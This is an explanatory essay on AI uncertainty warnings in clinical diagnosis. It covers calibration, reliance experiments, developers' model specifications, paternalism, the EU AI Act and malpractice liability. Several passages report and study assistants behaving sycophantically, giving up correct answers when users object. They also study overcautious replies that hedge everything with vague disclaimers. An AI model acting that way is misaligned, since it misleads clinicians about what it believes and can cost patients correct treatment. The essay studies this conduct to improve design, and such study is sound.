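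If an assistant's warning that its training data had little on a topic were accurate, it would help users judge the risk of error. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. One large model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. When the researchers trained a smaller model without some of the documents, its accuracy fell on the questions those documents covered. Current models are much stronger, so the percentages are out of date, but accuracy probably still rises with the number of relevant documents.

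A model can do well on a case it has never seen. Chanda and colleagues tested five language models on questions from dermatology case reports that first became public after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 answered 77.1% of 437 of these questions correctly without looking anything up. If it had warned users each time that it had never seen the case, the warning would have been true, but about three times in four it would have accompanied a correct answer. The same warning would have been a much better reason to doubt the weakest model, Gemma 3, which answered 37.5% of the same questions correctly.

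It is more useful to ask how likely the model is to be right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly before they answered it. The estimates were good on familiar kinds of question and carried over partly to others, but were poorly calibrated on new tasks, where users most need them. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe language models as unable to express uncertainty reliably, and add that their fluent, confident wording makes errors hard to notice.

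Outsiders can search the training text of a few models. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data for its OLMo models, released a tool called OLMoTrace. It finds long, distinctive passages in a reply that appear word for word in the training data and shows the user the documents that contain them. A match doesn't prove that the model drew on that document or that the document is right, and the tool misses facts that the training text expressed in other words. It also doesn't measure how much the model saw about a subject. Assistants whose developers keep the training data private can't offer this kind of search.

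An assistant that searches before answering can base its warnings on what it found. Chanda and colleagues' system searched guidelines and textbooks, or past case reports, judged whether it had found enough to answer, and tried again up to twice if it had not. It found enough for 45.5% of the benchmark questions and 43.8% of those from new case reports, so a warning such as "I found little about this" would appear on more than half of the questions. The researchers suggest testing systems that flag weak searches. They compared the models only on questions where the search succeeded, so their results don't show how often the flagged answers would have been right.

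### When the user objects

The assistant suggests Lyme disease, and the clinician replies that this is ringworm, which they see every week. The assistant may keep its answer and explain why, keep it but add so many doubts that little of it is left, or agree that ringworm is more likely. After either of the last two replies, the patient probably goes home with antifungal cream, as in the original case, and the clinician may also think the assistant confirmed ringworm.

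Some change of mind is warranted, because an objection is evidence. How strong it is depends on how much likelier the user is to object when the assistant is wrong than when it is right:

odds that the assistant is right, after the objection = odds before × P(user objects, if the assistant is right) / P(user objects, if the assistant is wrong)

In the earlier figures, the assistant is right on 78% of such rashes and clinicians on 60%. Assume there are two possible diagnoses and that their mistakes are independent. Before the clinician objects, the odds that the assistant is right are 0.78 / 0.22, or about 3.5 to 1. A clinician objects in 40% of cases where the assistant is right and 60% where it is wrong, so an objection lowers the odds to about 2.4 to 1 and the probability from 78% to 70%. The assistant should be slightly less confident in Lyme disease but still give it as the answer. If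 the clinician repeats the objection more firmly, the probability should hardly change, because a confident person would do that whether right or wrong. On questions where users do worse than guessing, an objection is a slight reason to keep the answer.

New evidence can justify reversing the answer. Suppose the clinician adds that a skin scraping shows fungus under the microscope, which happens with 80% of ringworm rashes and 5% of Lyme rashes. That finding alone would cut the probability of Lyme disease from 78% to 18%, and an assistant would be right to switch to ringworm.

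A sycophantic assistant changes its answer to please the user, and it may give a respectable reason. For example, when a clinician disputes its diagnosis, it might reply, "You may be right, I have limited experience of rashes on dark skin." That can be true and still be sycophantic. One way to tell is to ask whether the assistant would have given the same caveat if the clinician had agreed with the diagnosis. If the caveat appears only after an objection, the rarity of the case did not prompt it.

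Models also change their answers for reasons other than sycophancy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models changed their answers when someone challenged them, reworded the question, or asked exactly the same question again. Measuring sycophancy therefore requires comparing how often answers change after an objection with how often they change after a neutral repeat of the question.

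In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) put mathematical and medical questions to three assistants and then objected to their answers. The assistants gave way in 58.2% of cases, changing a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of all cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. They must have abandoned more than 14.7% of their correct answers, because that figure is a share of all cases, including those where the first answer was wrong. Objections that cited a source were the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Newer models have replaced all three assistants, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

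An assistant that never gave way would have missed three corrections for every error it avoided. But the researchers knew the true answers and could push the assistant towards the right one whenever it was wrong, which real users often can't do. To find out whether an assistant gives way too easily, a developer needs the same two counts that the break-even rule uses for people, collected with objections that are right about as often as users are.

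Backing down when challenged can also make people trust the assistant less later. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One participant rejected its answer after noticing that it answered simple questions inconsistently. When participants tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, which could include telling ChatGPT it was wrong, they submitted the same final answer in 44 of 47 attempts. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight.

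### How people respond to reasons, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was right on half of them. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both an explanation and sources. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported rates, and the final one assumes people would treat a more accurate assistant the same way.

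| What came with the answer | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with an incorrect answer | Final accuracy, assistant right 50% of the time | Final accuracy, assistant right 78% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 57.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 64.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 64.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 67.4% |

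People agreed with the bare answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the correct answer often went against a participant's intuition. The clinician with the Lyme patient is in a similar position, and the top row suggests that a correct answer with no support is easy to reject. Kim and colleagues did not record participants' first answers, so these rates of agreement don't show how often people changed their minds.

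Explanations made people agree more with both correct and incorrect answers. Sources alone made people agree more with correct answers and less with incorrect ones, which is rare among the designs covered so far and means they would pass the break-even test at any level of accuracy. But for an assistant that is right 78% of the time, giving both explanations and sources looks best, because there are so many correct answers that people might otherwise reject.

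Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. Those who clicked were right more often, both when the assistant was wrong (37.0% versus 24.2%) and when it was right (81.7% versus 74.8%), though the difference may partly reflect who chose to click. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which an assistant can't guarantee. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had gone against the assistant because it gave no sources, which would have hurt their accuracy whenever it was right.

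Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which acted as an unintended warning. In one, the assistant answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share near half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether one would also make people reject a correct answer. An assistant runs that risk when it diagnoses Lyme disease in one sentence and partly withdraws the diagnosis in the next.

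In a study preregistered in June 2026 and published in August, Chanda and colleagues recorded physicians' answers before they saw the assistant's, which Kim and colleagues had not done. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the assistant's answer and its citations. Before giving a final answer, they judged whether each citation supported the assistant's answer, and their reliance on the assistant depended heavily on that judgement.

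| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant was right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Only the physician was right: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The lower row covers only 48 decisions, and because the researchers did not control which citations looked supportive, it shows an association and not a causal effect. Still, it suggests where a caveat could help. Where no citation seemed supportive, physicians were already sceptical and made 17 good switches and two bad ones. An extra warning there could have prevented at most two mistakes while putting 17 corrections at risk. Fifteen of the 17 bad switches happened where a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. An assistant would have a much better reason to warn if it could recognise that a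 source was on the right topic but didn't establish the answer.

A caveat on every reply would do worse. If it had made physicians treat all of the assistant's answers as they treated those without supportive citations, they would have avoided about 13 of their 17 bad switches but lost about 52 of their 110 good ones.

### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their assistants should behave. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, and Anthropic also uses the document in training. OpenAI introduced the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution's ideals, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's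 admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

When Claude disagrees with a user, Askell and Carlsmith want it to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". They call a deliberately vague answer meant to placate someone "epistemic cowardice" and consider it a breach of honesty. Claude should also disagree with experts when it has good reason to, including a clinician who is wrong about a rash. OpenAI puts more emphasis on who makes the decision. It asks the model to raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, but not to treat its guess about what a user would eventually decide as the user's decision (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Mowshowitz reads this as an instruction to warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it.

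Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. They also want it to avoid excessive disclaimers and poor medical answers given out of caution. They worry that training on a narrow rule can affect a model's behavior more broadly. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Their definition of deception includes technically true statements and selective emphasis that create a false impression. By that standard, a true remark about rare cases could mislead the clinician if it suggested that ringworm was the safer diagnosis. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI asks its models to be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about.

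Anthropic and OpenAI also worry about people depending on their models. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it, but they ask Claude to favour independent thinking over reliance on Claude. OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

These demands conflict once the clinician has objected twice. Honesty requires the assistant to keep giving Lyme disease as the likelier diagnosis, at about 70%, but respect for the clinician's judgement suggests that it should stop arguing. It can do both by leaving the decision to the clinician. It could help write the prescription for antifungal cream while stating once, plainly, that it still thinks Lyme disease is more likely and what would settle the question. Askell and Carlsmith describe the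 same approach for a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong. But the programmer's choice mostly affects the programmer, while the clinician's affects a patient. This difference matters for the discussion of autonomy in the next section.

Encouraging independence can also reduce accuracy. If the assistant is right more often than the clinician, encouraging the clinician to reason alone will mean that some patients miss out on the right diagnosis today, even if the clinician is better for it in a year. A trainee might want that encouragement and a busy specialist might not, and the assistant often can't tell which one is asking.

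The documents also give little help with the hardest part. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. An example in which everyone knows the user is mistaken would have this fault, because in a real consultation nobody knows that yet. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of an earlier version, which ranked the rule against sycophancy above the advice to express uncertainty. Users have to override a higher-level rule explicitly, while context alone can set aside a lower-level one. If OpenAI has kept that order, its assistant could reasonably drop its caveats for a clinician who wants short answers, but it could not start agreeing with everything the clinician wrote.

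### Two replies to the clinician

The clinician uploads the photograph and writes that the rash appeared six days ago, is now 12 centimetres across and looks like ringworm. The first reply hedges everything:

> "This could be early Lyme disease, but I may be wrong. Rashes are hard to assess from a photograph, and this could also be ringworm, eczema or another condition. I may not have seen many cases like this one. Please use your clinical judgement and consult a specialist if you are unsure."

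Every sentence in the reply is true, but almost all of them would be equally true of any other rash. Like the original warning, the reply casts doubt on Lyme disease but not on ringworm, so the clinician will probably keep their first answer. That would have been a good result if the assistant had been wrong. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested something similar with 199 computer science students whose chatbot tutor often gave poor help on a difficult question. When the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy, 42% of students left their first answer unchanged, compared with 36% without the reminder. The paper concludes that disclaimers may reduce over-reliance on wrong advice, but the same reluctance to change an answer would hurt students whose tutor was right.

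The reply also urges caution without specifying what to check. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a research review that found warnings about chatbot errors had weak and mixed effects. The reviewers distinguish four steps: doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully, and acting differently as a result. The first reply might make the clinician doubt the diagnosis, but it doesn't help with the other three.

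The second reply says which part is uncertain and why:

> "I think early Lyme disease is more likely than ringworm, mainly because the rash has grown to 12 centimetres in six days, which is fast for ringworm. Ringworm usually has a scaly edge, but I can't tell from this photograph whether this rash has one. I suggest checking for scale and taking a skin scraping if you find it. A negative blood test would not rule out Lyme disease this early."

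This gives the clinician a reason to reconsider the first answer and something to look for on the patient's leg. If the edge is smooth, they will probably switch to Lyme disease and prescribe antibiotics. If they find scale and reply that the rash is ringworm, their objection includes evidence on the point the assistant was unsure of, so the assistant should become less confident.

The second reply is also more persuasive when it is wrong, because it contains an explanation, and Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with incorrect answers. An assistant can also express doubt about the wrong thing, such as the scale when it has misjudged how fast ringworm grows. The request to examine the edge gives the clinician a chance to catch a wrong diagnosis, but only if they look. A clinician who accepts the second reply without examining the patient again will switch from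 wrong answers to right ones more often than with the first reply, but will also switch more often from right answers to wrong ones.

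## Respecting the user's autonomy

The clinician can ignore either of those replies, just as they could have ignored the original warning. But the warning changed what they did. It was true, and the clinician could still choose any diagnosis, so it is not obvious whether the warning informed them or steered them.

Autonomy here means deciding for one's own reasons, with the relevant information and the power to choose otherwise. *Ethics in conversation* (2023), which assesses an automated voice agent used in healthcare, has a similar definition that includes acting "according to their own reasons and motives". People can decide autonomously and still be wrong. They can also reach the right answer without exercising autonomy, as when a clinician accepts a model's correct diagnosis of Lyme disease without a second look at the rash.

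*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) distinguishes rational control over a system from physical control. It adds that people need time, knowledge, skills and accessible controls to intervene effectively. A clinician with two minutes left for the patient may be allowed to override the system but have too little time to work out whether they should.

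### How much each intervention restricts

The table runs from the least restrictive intervention to the most.

| Intervention | In the clinic | What the clinician gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Information on request | A link opens a count of similar training photographs | Nothing |
| Passive note | A small line under the prediction mentions that similar photographs were few | A glance |
| Prominent warning | A red box appears next to the prediction | Attention, whether or not they want to give it |
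| Required first answer | The prediction appears once the clinician has entered a diagnosis | Effort, and the option of seeing the prediction first |
| Delay | The prediction appears after 30 seconds | Time |
| Withheld prediction | The screen shows no diagnosis | The prediction itself |

The order depends partly on the details. A one-second delay is milder than a long form for the first answer, and hiding a prediction behind a button is milder than withholding it from the clinician.

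None of the six removes a diagnosis from the clinician's options. A clinician who can't see the model's prediction can still diagnose Lyme disease, but has one less reason to do so. The experiment in *Give Me a Choice* (2024) did remove options, by greying out actions that the decision support did not recommend so that participants could not select them.

A mild intervention isn't necessarily a safe one. The red box restricts the clinician very little, and it still cost the patient the antibiotics.

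### A true warning as disclosure

A clinician cannot tell from the screen that a model was trained on few images of rashes on dark skin, and might assume it was trained on thousands. Telling them would correct that assumption and leave the decision with them. On this view, a true warning gives them more freedom to choose, and a designer who withheld it would be interfering with their choice.

*Science communication paternalism and spillovers* (2025) quotes a principle that supports this view, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1991. Under this principle, if only knowledge and true belief matter, a person who controls the evidence someone else will use to decide what to believe should share all the relevant evidence that takes almost no effort to provide. Once the software has computed a rarity score, displaying the score takes almost no effort.

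The same principle counts against the original warning if the hospital knew that the model gets 78% of such rashes right and clinicians get 60%. Those figures are at least as relevant as the number of training photographs, and leaving them out makes the disclosure selective. If nobody has the figures, the designer can't be blamed for omitting them. But "Treat its suggestion with caution" is advice, not evidence, so Goldman's principle doesn't support that half of the warning.

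### When a warning becomes a nudge

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge. A red box is also a nudge if the designer made it red because people reject more predictions when the box is that colour.

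The same warning can be a disclosure or a nudge, depending on whether the designer wants to inform users or change their behaviour. If a trial found that clinicians understood the warning perfectly but changed none of their decisions, a designer who wanted to inform them would be satisfied, while one who wanted to change their behaviour would make the warning more prominent.

Defenders of nudges point out that no screen is neutral. A diagnosis shown alone in large type already pushes people towards agreeing with the model. They argue that since the designer can't avoid influencing the clinician, the designer may as well do it in the direction that helps.

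That is a good argument when the designer knows which direction helps. In the Lyme patient's case, the red box pushed the clinician away from the correct answer, which the plain screen would have pushed them towards. *Ethics in conversation* also requires that a system not unduly nudge people towards behaviour they would not rationally endorse. A clinician who learned that the model does better than clinicians on these rashes would probably not endorse a box that made them trust it less.

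Thaler and Sunstein think that whoever designs a nudge should be willing to defend it in public. A hospital could try this by telling its clinicians, "We made this box red so that you would follow the system less often. When the box appears, the system is right about 89% of the time." If clinicians then stopped responding to the box, its effect had depended on keeping them uninformed.

### Controlling information for someone's own good

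Paternalism is interfering with a person, without their consent, for their own good. In epistemic paternalism, that good is epistemic, usually having true beliefs, and the interference is usually controlling information. In the standard example, a judge deliberately breaks Goldman's principle by keeping a defendant's past crimes from the jury, because jurors might give them too much weight and reach a false verdict.

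Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority* lists Goldman (1991) and Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) among the few philosophers who think some epistemic paternalism is defensible. One of Croce's examples is a health department that requires clinicians to use prediction models so that they don't overestimate their own abilities.

The case for compulsion is that overconfident people see no need for help with their judgement, so a link they can ignore or a delay they can skip will mostly reach those who need it least. Hiding a prediction that is likely to mislead also protects the clinician from error, just as hiding a defendant's past crimes protects the jury.

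Withholding the model's prediction from the clinician with the Lyme patient fails by the paternalist's own standard of truth. The prediction was the best evidence available, and hiding it would have left the clinician with a diagnosis of ringworm. Interference is hardest to defend when the user was about to be right, because it takes away both some of their freedom and the correct answer. One case can't settle whether withholding predictions is the right policy, but anyone defending it needs figures showing that the hidden predictions would have done more harm than good.

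The same reasoning can justify hiding the warning. If clinicians read "few patients like this one" as "probably wrong", then information about rarity is like evidence of the defendant's past crimes, which is true and relevant but easy to give too much weight. Srinivasan and Thomason's idea of withholding reasons for doubt from users who already distrust the model follows this reasoning. Epistemic paternalism therefore favours hiding whatever people misuse, even if that makes them less cautious about AI, and a designer would have to find out whether people misuse the prediction or the warning.

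Croce also notes that philosophers have done little work on who is entitled to interfere. This is a real difficulty in the clinic, where the designer knows the training data but has never seen the patient, and the clinician who examined the patient knows nothing about the data.

### Interrupting someone who has stopped thinking

A person who accepts a prediction without any grounds is not deciding for their own reasons. Interrupting them therefore does not reduce their autonomy, and may restore some of it. John Stuart Mill similarly argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river.

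This is probably the best argument for friction, but the bystander in Mill's example knows the bridge is unsafe. The prediction of Lyme disease came from a group of predictions of which 78% are right.

Accepting a prediction without re-examining the patient can also be a reasoned decision. Doctors accept laboratory results without repeating the test because they know the laboratory is reliable. A clinician who knows the model's record on dark skin could follow it for the same reason. The software can't distinguish this clinician from one who has stopped paying attention, since both click "accept" after three seconds. A delay that gets the inattentive clinician to use their own judgement again therefore also wastes the informed clinician's time.

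The interruption also has to prompt the user to reason. The original warning didn't, so it left the clinician no more autonomous than before. Asking them to compare the rash with reference photographs would at least have given them something to reason with.

### When someone else bears the result

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin begins *Paternalism* by splitting Mill's principle of liberty into two claims. The first is that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason to restrict a person, and the second is that the person's own good never is. The essay examines only the second, because Dworkin assumes that almost nobody disputes the first.

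A wrong diagnosis harms the patient, and a wrong bail decision can harm the defendant. Friction that protects the patient or defendant is not paternalism towards the clinician or judge, because it isn't meant for their own good. Hospitals make surgical teams count their instruments before closing a wound, even if a surgeon would rather not. Someone using a chat assistant to choose their own hobby has a much stronger claim to be left alone.

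The argument removes the clinician's objection to a restriction, but it doesn't show that the restriction helps anyone. The Lyme patient needed the clinician to take the prediction seriously, so concern for the patient counts against the warning here. It could even support asking the clinician for a reason before they reject a prediction of Lyme disease. Anyone who would slow clinicians down before they accept a prediction, for the patient's sake, should also be willing to do so before they reject one if the figures support it.

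Patients have autonomy too. The clinician could have said, "The computer suggests Lyme disease and I think it's ringworm. Here is what each treatment involves." The patient could then have asked for antibiotics, a second opinion or an early return visit. None of the six interventions in the table tells the patient any of this.

### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Three of them bear directly on warnings:

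- They must be able to understand the system's relevant "capacities and limitations".
- They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output.
- They must be able to decide, in any situation, not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

The article doesn't require a warning on each rare input. A designer might meet the duty on automation bias through training or a general notice. The article mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, and it protects the freedom to reject a prediction but doesn't mention a freedom to see one. But a warning that an input is rare describes only a limitation of the model. The model's record on similar cases also shows its capacities, so providing that record fits the first duty better. Under the article, oversight should also aim to reduce risks to health, and a warning that makes clinicians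 miss more infections is hard to reconcile with that aim.

The law itself imposes friction for one use, the remote identification of people from their face or another physical feature. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone may act on it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where this requirement would be disproportionate under the law.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty will be hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, even a well-written warning about automation bias won't help in a clinic where nobody has time to act on it.

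Providers do not have to comply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, so designers still have no official standard for human oversight. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only postpones them.

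The rules for medical devices may change again. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that a proposed reform of device law would stop the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, from applying directly to AI medical devices. In *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects the EU to use that reform to settle how the two sets of rules fit together.

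In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 uses a test close to autonomy to decide which software counts as a medical device. Software that gives recommendations to health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a device if the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the system that reads the clinician's photograph would probably not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration issued new guidance on decision support in 2026, but the exclusion for images is in the statute.

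A rarity warning would do little to meet this test for software that reads no images, because it gives users a reason to doubt a recommendation without showing them its basis.

### Liability for overriding a model

People's right to override an AI means less if exercising it gets them sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, in which mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had disagreed with an AI.

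Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists who were being sued for missing something on a scan. One had missed a brain bleed, and the other an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers varied whether an AI had been involved, what it had found and whether participants learned its error rate. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

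| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| The AI also found no bleed, and participants learned how often such results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every condition. A radiologist who missed the bleed was about 23 percentage points more likely to lose the case when the AI had caught it than when the AI had also missed it. In the chest case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Bettelheim adds that fewer people ruled against the doctor when they had data on the AI's error rate.

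Evidence from Germany, where courts rely on experts they appoint rather than juries, supports a similar conclusion. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed judgements from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice.

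When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it less reasonable to reject the advice than to accept it. On a seven-point scale, the Americans gave rejecting it an average rating of 4.74 and accepting it 5.45. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting it got similar ratings. The American results match what *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found with 2,000 adults. Doctors therefore seem to have more legal room to override unusual advice than conventional advice.

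All of these scenarios begin with a harmed patient, so jurors never hear about a doctor who overrode a wrong prediction and saved someone. A doctor worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to follow the model, or to order extra tests, even when their own judgement is better. That worry has nothing to do with the patient's rash, but it would have helped the Lyme patient by pushing the clinician towards the correct diagnosis.

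A rarity warning could weaken that push, though none of these experiments included one, so this is a guess. If the clinician rejected the prediction and the Lyme patient sued, the clinician could cite the warning as a reason for not trusting it. Jurors might then be lenient, as they were when they knew the error rate. If the clinician instead followed a prediction that carried a warning and it turned out to be wrong, the patient's lawyer would cite the warning against them. Rejecting such a prediction would therefore be safer for the clinician, regardless of what is best for the patient.

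Asking users for their own answer before showing them the model's may offer some legal protection. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it. The study doesn't show whether people valued the independent judgement or just the extra effort.

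A warning that the final decision is the user's can respect their autonomy and also protect the company by shifting blame to them. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

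The American Medical Association wants new laws to shield physicians who use AI tools as intended. If such a law passes, the wording of warnings will matter a lot, because a clinician who follows a prediction marked "treat with caution" might no longer count as using the tool as intended.

### Giving users a say

Much of the conflict between helping people and respecting them depends on who makes the design choices. The clearest example is the warning threshold, because whoever sets it decides whether the clinician sees a warning.

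Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA assigns developers, healthcare organisations and physicians distinct responsibilities for clinical AI. Responsibility for the threshold could be divided similarly. The developer would publish how many correct and wrong predictions each possible threshold would flag. The hospital would choose one with its clinicians and some patients, since the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the developer has no special knowledge of. Letting each clinician choose separately would respect their autonomy more, but patients with the same rash would then be treated differently depending on which clinician they saw.

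Consent given in advance can make friction less objectionable. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* explains that paternalistic practices do not involve asking the person first, so a clinician who agreed beforehand to enter a first answer for every warned patient is not being treated paternalistically when later required to do so. But the clinician's consent doesn't cover the patient. The clinician also needs to know what they are agreeing to, including how many correct switches to the model's answer the measure is likely to prevent, and must be able to refuse without harming their career.

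Personal settings are useful for changing how warnings are presented. A clinician could shrink the red box to a line of text or ask for reference photographs every time. Letting clinicians turn warnings off completely is riskier, because those who do so may be the ones who trust the model too much. Most people never change a setting, so the default will determine what they see, and the hospital should choose it as carefully as it would choose a rule.

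If the system withholds a prediction, the clinician should be able to reveal it with one click and without asking anyone. A hospital that requires a written reason for rejecting a prediction should also require one for accepting a prediction that carries a warning, because requiring a reason only for rejections would nudge clinicians toward accepting.

The easiest measure is to tell users how often predictions that carry a warning turn out to be right. This answers much of the objection to nudging, because it gives users a reason they can weigh. The hospital still has to calculate that rate from the right group of cases. The clinician with the Lyme patient should see the 78% rate for patients with dark skin, not the 89% rate for all predictions that carry a warning.

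## Testing whether the warning works

The break-even rule depends on how often people make good switches and bad switches, with and without the warning. A hospital can measure these four rates on past cases whose true diagnoses it knows, so the experiment puts no patient at risk.

### The two-stage experiment

1. Collect past cases that the software flags as rare inputs. Include plenty where the model was right as well as plenty where it was wrong.
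2. Assign participants at random to a group that sees the warning or a group that doesn't.
3. Show a case without the prediction and record the participant's first answer.
4. Show the prediction, with or without the warning.
5. Record the final answer.
6. Take the cases where the first answer and the prediction differed, and analyse those where the model was right separately from those where it was wrong.

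Researchers call this a two-stage design, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it. Studies need to count cases where the first answer matched the prediction separately, because a warning can also make people abandon a right answer that the model had predicted.

Three measures summarise the results:

correct reliance = good switches / (good switches + cases of wrongly staying)

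correct self-reliance = cases of correctly staying / (cases of correctly staying + bad switches)

appropriate reliance ratio = correct reliance / (1 − correct self-reliance)

Correct reliance is the rate of good switching, *g* in the break-even rule. Correct self-reliance is 1 − *b*, where *b* is the rate of bad switching, so the ratio is *g* / *b*. A ratio of 1 means people switch to wrong answers as readily as to right ones. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, correct reliance was 110 / (110 + 61), or 64%, and correct self-reliance was 31 / (31 + 17), or 65%, so the ratio was about 1.8.

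When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can switch from the right answer to a wrong one that the model didn't suggest. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines both rates by whether the final answer is right, so this switch counts as a failure of self-reliance even though the person didn't follow the model. Test designers should decide how to count such switches before collecting data.

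### A worked example

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson used this design to compare three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. They recruited 400 people online. Each answered two difficult law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some participants saw the plain advice, which gave an answer and a short explanation. The others saw one of three altered versions:

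- a disclaimer, which added a fixed reminder to check the information
- uncertainty highlighting, which coloured the words to which the model had assigned a low probability
- an implicit answer, which argued for an answer without stating it

The table gives the results for the law questions.

| Version of the advice | Correct reliance | Correct self-reliance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
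| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

Highlighting made people better at resisting wrong advice, with bad switching falling from 56% to 38% (p = .01). They also accepted less of the right advice. Good switching fell by 14 points, though this drop was not statistically significant (p = .1). The ratio of the two drops is 18 / 14, or 1.29, so highlighting does more good than harm only if *h* / *o* is below 1.29.

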